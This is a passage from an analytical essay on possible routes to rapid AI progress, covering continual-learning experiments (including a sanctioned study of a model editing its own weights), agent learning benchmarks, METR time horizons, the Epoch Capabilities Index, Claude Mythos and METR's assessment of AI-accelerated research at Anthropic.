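4. It applies the update, clears temporary weights from the fast block and starts using the new ones.

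The slower block's existing weights stay fixed, so the transfer can't overwrite them. Developers would include the extra weights from the start and switch them on as needed, so a model could eventually run out of them.

In the second stage, "dreaming", the model writes practice text about the new material, and the system picks the examples likely to change the model's weights most. The system fine-tunes separate copies of the model on these examples, then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write the kind of text that raised a copy's test score.

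The clearest test of forgetting involved Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that the models had not seen in training. When a model learned one language alone, every version of the new method translated at least as well as a plain model with the same material in its context. When the models learned both languages in turn, the plain model lost most of its gains. The version with three consolidation stages kept nearly all of its gains and did better than the versions with one or two. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot so much that it did worse than the plain model on at least one language.

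That is a strong result, though the sequence included only two languages. The gains were smaller in other tests. Consolidation raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 73.8% to 79.2% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while a standard reinforcement learning method reached 76.4%. Without the added weights, the model trained with consolidation still scored 78.2%, so the extra capacity accounted for only one percentage point of the gain.

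Google Research publicised the work in its October 2026 post *The sleep framework*, which some readers took to mean that the model improves itself unsupervised. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that the post describes a fixed architecture and training rules that people define.

### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited its own weights instead of being trained. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its weights, a Python workspace and its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could run itself 20 times to test an edit. The software blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

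Eight sessions included a final check on reserved problems. The model withdrew its edit in five of them and submitted one in the other three. The best submitted edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and the third made no significant difference.

The best edit changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space. Before the edit, the model often failed because it could not stop writing. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edit seems mostly to have helped the model stop, and there is little sign that it learned new mathematics.

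Fan and colleagues say accuracy only rose over the eight sessions. But The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. A continual learner would have to make its second edit on top of its first and keep the benefits of both.

The model also repaired a copy of itself after the researchers overwrote part of one layer with random noise. The repair raised accuracy from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model correctly identified the damaged part but also altered 19 others. Without the other 19 changes, the repair would have restored accuracy to 55%.

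A stronger model can make a much larger difference to a weak one. The Rio Times describes an experiment by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit probably brought out ability that the small model already had, since such a small change leaves little room for storing new knowledge.

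### Storing new facts

A model that keeps learning might store new facts, get better at one job or acquire a new skill, and each of these needs separate evidence. Researchers have shown that a model can store facts in its weights, though unreliably. Improvement at a job has come mostly from keeping earlier work in the model's context, and the evidence for lasting new skills is limited to small models and short tests.

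Behrouz and colleagues tested how well models store facts by having them study short passages and then answer questions without access to the text. The second column below shows accuracy after a single passage, and the third after 200 passages in one training run.

| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passage | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data | 46.7% | 43.2% |
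| Sleep framework with four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| The same without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Training on the text alone barely helped. Most of the gain came from having the model write its own practice material, which SEAL already did, and the newer method added two or three points. Even then, the model got more than half the questions wrong, although a model given the passage could look up the answers.

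Researchers at Georgia Tech tested Synapse, a method in which one language model trains on news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers written by another. To make sure no model already knew the facts, they invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup. According to Inc. Russia, Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of questions correctly with Synapse and 63.3% with one of the best other methods. For Gemma 3, the figures were 79.1% and 53.7%. Synapse's advantage was largest on questions that required connecting several events. Looking up facts in a database still worked better for exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane.

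This suggests using a model's weights to understand how facts fit together and an external store to hold details. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists combining the two as one of the field's open challenges.

### Getting better at one job

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents improve with experience. Its six domains are software engineering, radio monitoring, epidemiology, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. In each, an agent works through a series of related problems with a hidden structure it couldn't know in advance. Experts checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

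In the database task, for example, the agent has to answer 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. An agent that remembers the layout should soon need very few. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

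A high score alone would not show learning, because a strong model might do well from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each agent twice, once with its experience and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculate:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its work in context, had a gain of 25.4%. For comparison, an agent that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. This system clearly learned in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all in software engineering, poker or epidemiology. No system found the hidden structure in epidemiology.

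More capable models did not always learn better. Claude Opus 4.7, also given its full history, gained 19.5%, although the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap.

Two later benchmarks include newer models. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another and that an agent must pass in order. Agents can keep notes and skills but can't change their weights. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 33.2% of assignments.

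These scores reflect both learning and general ability. An agent that passed each assignment it reached 75% of the time would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete all five in 24% of tasks, very close to Opus 5's results. This gives no clear sign that earlier assignments made later ones easier, though later ones may be harder, which would hide some learning. The median gain from feedback and a second attempt was 5.3 percentage points, which shows that agents can correct a mistake when someone points it out, but not that they learn to avoid it next time.

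In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on series of machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. They compared a copy of each agent that kept its conversation, files and code from earlier problems with a copy that started every problem afresh.

Experience made all five models faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol finished slightly worse on average with experience than without. Part of the early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3, since an agent scored zero until it had one.

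That speed is valuable to an employer who pays by the hour. But the researchers found that final solutions were not consistently better with relevant lessons from earlier work than with shuffled lessons or none. The agents could keep useful knowledge without using it well. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs per agent, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Memory files as a substitute for new weights

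Asawa and colleagues also compared several ways of keeping notes with leaving the whole history in the context. The table shows the gain from experience, and its last two columns cover the systems that compress or select the history.

| Model | Whole history | Notepad the model maintains | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
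| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, and most of the table supports this. But Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, tied with plain context on gain and cost about the same. Gemini did slightly better with a notepad, though within the margin of error. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, was the worst value at $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for plain context with the same model.

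The comparison also favours plain context because the tasks are short. Most consist of a few dozen problems, so most of the history can stay in the context. Years of work at a company would not fit, so the agent would need to compress the history, with the losses that the notepad results suggest.

The trade-off between stability and plasticity also applies to notes. When conditions changed, GPT-5.4 with plain context lost almost all the benefit of earlier experience and had to adapt again. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained the most but adapted less well to new information. Agents also held on to early wrong conclusions, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

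Interference can also occur when the model's weights stay fixed. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds and saved instructions that had worked. An instruction saved from one kind of repair could make the agent worse at another. Storing the same instructions separately for each kind of repair raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger trial, separate storage scored 0.063 higher than shared storage and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so shared storage did slightly worse than never updating.

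This is close to catastrophic forgetting in text form, and the remedy resembles adding capacity for each task. It has a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide which tasks belong together. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, also found a counterpart to protection. Programs that automatically improve an agent produced gains that built on one another only when the programs checked for lost abilities.

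Notes have practical advantages over weights, because an employer can read, correct or delete them and can move them to a newer model. At present they are a partial substitute for learning in the weights, and they work better for facts about a workplace than for skills that a worker builds through practice.

### Learning a new skill

A skill is harder to test than a fact, because the agent has to apply it to something it hasn't seen. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing benchmarks mainly check whether agents can find information in long conversations or documents. Their benchmark uses controlled series of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test whether agents can combine what they learned earlier and ignore irrelevant experience. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) is a similar test for agents that act in physical surroundings. The agents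 practise two simple tasks and then attempt a harder one.

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much teaching a model needs. In one part, an agent attempts a computation, then receives a lesson, either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. It must then do the same computation on new inputs. The table shows how many of 50 such tasks it solved.

| Model | Answer, explanation and code | Answer alone |
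|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 94% | 6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 32% |

An agent that can see the code can make a lot of progress by changing the inputs, so the second column is better evidence of learning. The answer alone did help the stronger models. Among tasks that GPT-5.4 answered under every condition, it got 56.5% right with no lesson, 73.9% with the answer alone and 95.7% with everything. But the lesson stayed in the context throughout, so these figures show that models can use a lesson, not that they would still have the skill in a later session.

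Another part of the benchmark is closer to learning from experience. The agent solves a mystery by asking up to 20 questions, and the researchers compare its score on a new mystery with and without the records of six earlier ones. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 24.5 out of 100 without the records and 37.1 with them. It was the only one of five models whose improvement was clearly larger than chance, and Kimi K2 Thinking did slightly worse with the records.

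The third part, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, provides less evidence about learning because it doesn't compare the agent with one that lacks experience. It does show why a final score can mislead. In a version without incidents such as machine faults, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended the year with a $495 profit but averaged a $10 loss over the year, because it recovered only late in the year.

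*ContinualSkillBench* has agents build a library of skills over 100 linked tasks in each of five domains. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, but how much it helped varied widely by model and domain.

The translation experiment is still the best evidence that a model can keep learning skills that it stores in its weights. In that experiment, a small model learned two languages one after the other without forgetting the first. No comparable experiment shows a model learning a trade such as bookkeeping or video editing through months of practice.

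### Gradual progress, and the experiment nobody has published

So far progress looks gradual. Researchers have been trying to reduce forgetting for more than 35 years, and the newest methods mostly improve on their predecessors by a few points. The sleep framework combines existing parts, including LoRA-like added weights and training data the model writes itself, as in SEAL, and each part contributes to the result. Adding more consolidation stages improved translation with no sudden change from one stage to the next.

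The self-editing experiment comes closest to showing a threshold. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen made no edits, the 4- and 9-billion versions broke themselves, and only the 27-billion version improved. This might be an emergent ability, but Fan and colleagues compared only four sizes and showed only one session for each of the smaller ones. Even the 27-billion version withdrew its edit in most sessions. A larger model might make better edits, or it might have fewer simple faults left to fix.

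The experiments used small models, so the methods could work better or worse in larger ones. The sleep framework's largest test model had 8 billion parameters, while Transformer cites an estimate of about a trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. There is some evidence that larger LLMs forget more, so a method that works on a small model might fail on a large one. But if a method's benefit grows with scale, small tests would understate it, as they did with the transformer architecture.

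Agent benchmarks use much larger models, up to Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3, but the agents learn only through context, notes and files. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes weights, though they hope other researchers will add some. Their results can't show whether such a method would raise the 25% gain to 30% or to 90%, and a sudden jump from lifelong learning would depend on that difference.

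The missing experiment would update a leading model's weights from a long run of real work and compare it with an otherwise identical model that only keeps notes. It would need thousands of jobs, since many small losses of ability might go unnoticed over a few dozen. The model would also have to work out for itself which experiences matter, because in current methods, as Liu points out, people still supply neatly packaged data. The researchers would then retest the model's old abilities, including its safety behaviour, since earlier test results might no longer apply. Pooling lessons from many copies would be a further step, which none of these experiments includes.

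## What frontier models and AI companies show so far

Until somebody publishes that experiment, the best evidence about which pathway AI is on comes from frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Their progress so far looks most like gradual integration. Companies release somewhat better models every few weeks, and no release in 2026 has been much more than half a year ahead of the trend. But the trend may be getting steeper, partly because researchers are using AI to build its successors.

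### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To measure it, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

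Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Employers usually need a higher success rate than half. With a β of 0.56, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are a twelfth as long as h.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
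| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models, on harder tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

METR's David Rein explains the second figure in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on new tasks with checkable answers and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

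METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. It then added longer tasks to its task set and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the revised figures that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is also a doubling every 3.6 months, so on this measure public models have improved at roughly the same pace since progress sped up in early 2024.

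The estimates in the table are too imprecise to establish that progress surged in early 2026 and then slowed, although they appear to show this. Lee notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the estimate for Opus 4.6 has an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace.

The range is so wide because METR has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 59-minute horizon estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet depended on 14 tasks in the most important range of task lengths. The model completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of those that take two to four hours, which pulled the estimate below an hour. Adding long tasks is expensive. To time two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work.

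Doubling the time horizon also doesn't always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that improved steadily would have appeared to jump as it passed through the easy stretch.

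In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are too unlike real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit the resources a model can use. Witkin also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and too closely connected to METR. These problems are serious when the horizon is used to draw conclusions about jobs, but they matter less for comparing one model with the next.

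METR has begun to test judgement too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks. The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The table compares some of the record scores in Epoch AI's data with a line that starts at GPT-5's score and rises at that rate. The last score is from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026.

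| Model | Date | Score | Line from GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 154.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.6 | 6.4 |

Fable 5.2 was about five and a half months ahead of the trend line. Some of that gap may be measurement error, since the 90% interval for Fable 5 alone is more than six points wide. The gap is a very small jump by the measure AI Impacts applied to other technologies, under which a ten-year jump would take 140 points.

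OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 about a week later. If one company had made a discovery that its rival lacked, the rival would probably have needed longer to catch up. Both companies may have sped up for the same reasons, or OpenAI may have found its own way to the same level.

The index also reflects some abilities more than others. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

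### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only two months after Opus 4.6. The model was alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems, and many people took it as a sign that AI progress had suddenly accelerated.

The best evidence for a jump was Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's version combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented about six months of progress on this index in two months, a jump of four months.

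Anthropic also fitted two straight lines to its scores, one for earlier models and one for later ones. If the second line starts at Opus 4.5, it is 1.86 times as steep as the first. If it starts at Opus 4.6, it is 4.28 times as steep, but that slope depends almost entirely on Mythos.

METR's data show a rise as well. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of one hour at 80% reliability, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos four hours. The horizon therefore doubled twice in two months, which would normally have taken about seven months.

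Larger scale is one possible explanation. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. An unusually large training run brings forward progress that would have come later, and the developer can't keep enlarging its models at the same rate.

The choice of benchmarks may have exaggerated the jump. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and to long tasks that agents do alone, where Mythos was especially strong. Mythos's score converts to about 161 on the public scale, close to the industry's trend. But a commenter under the essay points out that this conversion uses the same Anthropic data. The difference is that the public trend includes OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had been slightly behind them, so some of its jump was catching up. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the public index sixteen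 days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

AI-assisted research seems the least likely explanation for Mythos. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Any help would have come from earlier models, such as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's researchers said doubled their productivity. Todd thinks such reports are inflated, because METR found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. Greenblatt put the true productivity gain from Mythos, a stronger model, at about 1.6-fold. Todd estimates that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold, because research also needs computing power.

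Todd's remaining possibility is that models were learning general skills that work for tasks of any length, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes. If so, a model that can manage several weeks of work might soon manage several months. Another commenter doubts this because a junior programmer who handles multi-week tasks well still can't lead a project that takes years.

Later models help distinguish these explanations. Scores should jump once and then rise at the old rate after a single unusually large training run, but keep rising more steeply if research had become faster. Anthropic's next public models seemed to fit the first pattern. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, scored less than a point above Opus 4.6 on the public index, and Opus 4.8 added only two more points in May.

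By the autumn, Mythos looked more like an early point on a steeper trend than an isolated jump. Anthropic had trained three further models without releasing them, and METR saw their scores. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be consistent with a single step at Mythos, but that the internal models rule it out. Including the internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

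Its effect on computer security was still larger than its place on any index would suggest, which can happen when a trend crosses a threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR saw those unreleased models because Anthropic had invited it to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and measures of algorithmic efficiency. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

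In conclusions published on 5 November, METR said Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

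METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. This is evidence against scale explaining the whole period, even if Mythos was an unusually large model.

The table shows how much AI would be speeding up progress if METR's 80% is right. At a pace of 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI would make progress 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as fast.

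| Current pace compared with the past | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.67 |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.10 |

METR's estimate is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which is lower than the figure for Anthropic alone. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

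Staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Todd's figures for Mythos imply that progress rises roughly as productivity to the power of 0.39, so a 1.67-fold speed-up would require a nearly fourfold gain in productivity, about a third of what staff reported. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that a similar survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

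People still directed the research. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted them, and METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. METR also found no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

The main objection is that outsiders can't check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and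 could help others go faster. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work.

METR listed several ways it could be wrong, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster than it is. The index focuses on tasks a computer can check. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use.

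The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This may be compatible with METR's finding about computation, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

Anthropic's own public estimate had been slightly lower. In its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report said the true figure was plausibly above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

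A doubled pace would mean that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. One would expect this in the early stages of AI speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating by itself. Whether it would depends on the returns to research in the feedback equation.

### What companies report about automated research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this figure, and people supervised the work. An AI that leads a project may still depend on people for the hardest part.

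OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that staff give them, for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates, made by treating the ranges as single lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's curve through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
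| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% result is less certain because it extrapolates the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. Staff may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. Naam reaches a similar figure from OpenAI's more detailed data. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, he estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

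Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. The extrapolated benchmark horizon at 80% reliability is 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours above, but much of that gap may come from how people measure time. METR times skilled programmers who are new to a project, and they can take up to ten times as long as somebody who knows it well. This doesn't fully explain the gap at 80%. Real work seems to contain many short tasks that agents still fail for other reasons, such as unclear instructions or faulty tools.

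Success also varied a lot by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% that involved launching one and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. Uneven progress like this makes the last bottleneck important.

Even when agents succeed, they can be less independent than they appear. In OpenAI's earlier data, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power, so it is unclear how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

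Researchers find the agents useful. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. When a separate question asked about staff instead, the median was 40% of the team.

A more controlled test gave weaker results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours of work. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by a further 1% and 1.5%. Both were several months behind the frontier by November, so newer models may do better.

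### Results on real work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index.

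Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But when doing research, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by reviewing their own work. These look like failures of judgement rather than knowledge, and METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design evaluations.

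This is one small organisation with high standards, and a model can save an employee a lot of time without meeting those standards. But the result shows why a record score on an index need not lead to sudden changes at work.

AI has improved faster on freelance projects, though from a low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI produces work that a paying client would accept, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When the test was introduced, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3%, and Fable 5 15.8%. Fable 5 was less than five points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the Epoch index, so a modest gain in general ability came with nearly twice as many acceptable projects.

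A firm that gave all such work to Fable 5 would still have to reject or repair about five projects in six, which is a good reason to adopt AI slowly. Spending on AI has still grown quickly. Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Firms can spend heavily on AI as an assistant long before they trust it enough to reorganise jobs around it.

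### Why smooth data can't rule out the other pathways

The record so far favours gradual integration, but only weakly, because the other two pathways could have produced nearly the same data.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, unlike the Celsius scale, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A model that scores higher is probably better, but nobody can say how much better. Ability could therefore jump while an index rises in a straight line, or change only slightly when the index jumps.

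Capability can also rise steadily while the method behind it changes. OpenAI's gains came mainly from reasoning until early 2026, when its pretraining began to improve much faster too. Yet the record score on the Epoch index rose at close to its usual rate from GPT-5.2 Pro to Fable 5. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports Ord's concern that the sudden improvement in pretraining may be a measurement artefact, which would weaken the example.

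Current tests also barely measure learning on the job. On METR's tasks and most benchmarks, a model starts each problem without experience of the previous ones. A model that could learn for months would score about the same on its first day as one that couldn't, so METR's time horizon might not rise when models gained that ability.

A new paradigm could also go unnoticed because charts of the frontier show only the best model at each date. If an unfamiliar method scored 100 on the Epoch index today and gained 40 points a year, while leading LLMs started at 174 and gained 14, the new method would overtake them after 74 / 26 ≈ 2.8 years. The record would rise by 14 points a year until then and by 40 afterwards. Someone who followed only the record would have no warning of the change, just as someone who tracked only the fastest Atlantic crossing could not have foreseen planes.

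Rapid progress also does not show that a stall is far away. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand as quickly. Kinniment and colleagues found no slowdown by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

The record so far should change people's minds only a little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone starts by giving each of the three pathways a 33% chance. They think the chance of seeing data like these by now was 90% if gradual integration will bring the jump, 70% if continual learning will, and 50% if a discovery after a stall will. They should now put gradual integration at 43%, continual learning at 33% and a discovery after a stall at 24%.

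## How forecasters and experts weigh the pathways

That calculation started with equal odds for the three pathways. Many people who build or forecast AI have stronger views about which is more likely, but questions in surveys and on forecasting sites are usually about when AI will reach some level rather than how.

### What surveys say about the route

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

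Whether this supports a paradigm shift depends on what respondents counted as a current approach. Genewein and colleagues also see a fairly broad consensus that today's mix of pretraining, fine-tuning, reasoning and tools is not enough for human-level AI. But they class most of the missing pieces, including continual learning, as evolutions of the present paradigm rather than paradigm shifts, because many researchers are already working on them with frontier-scale models.

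People who expect continual learning or Byrnes's brain-like algorithm could therefore have answered "very unlikely". So could people who expect gradual integration, if they took "scaling up" to mean only making models bigger. The survey is evidence against size alone being enough, but none of the three pathways depends on size alone.

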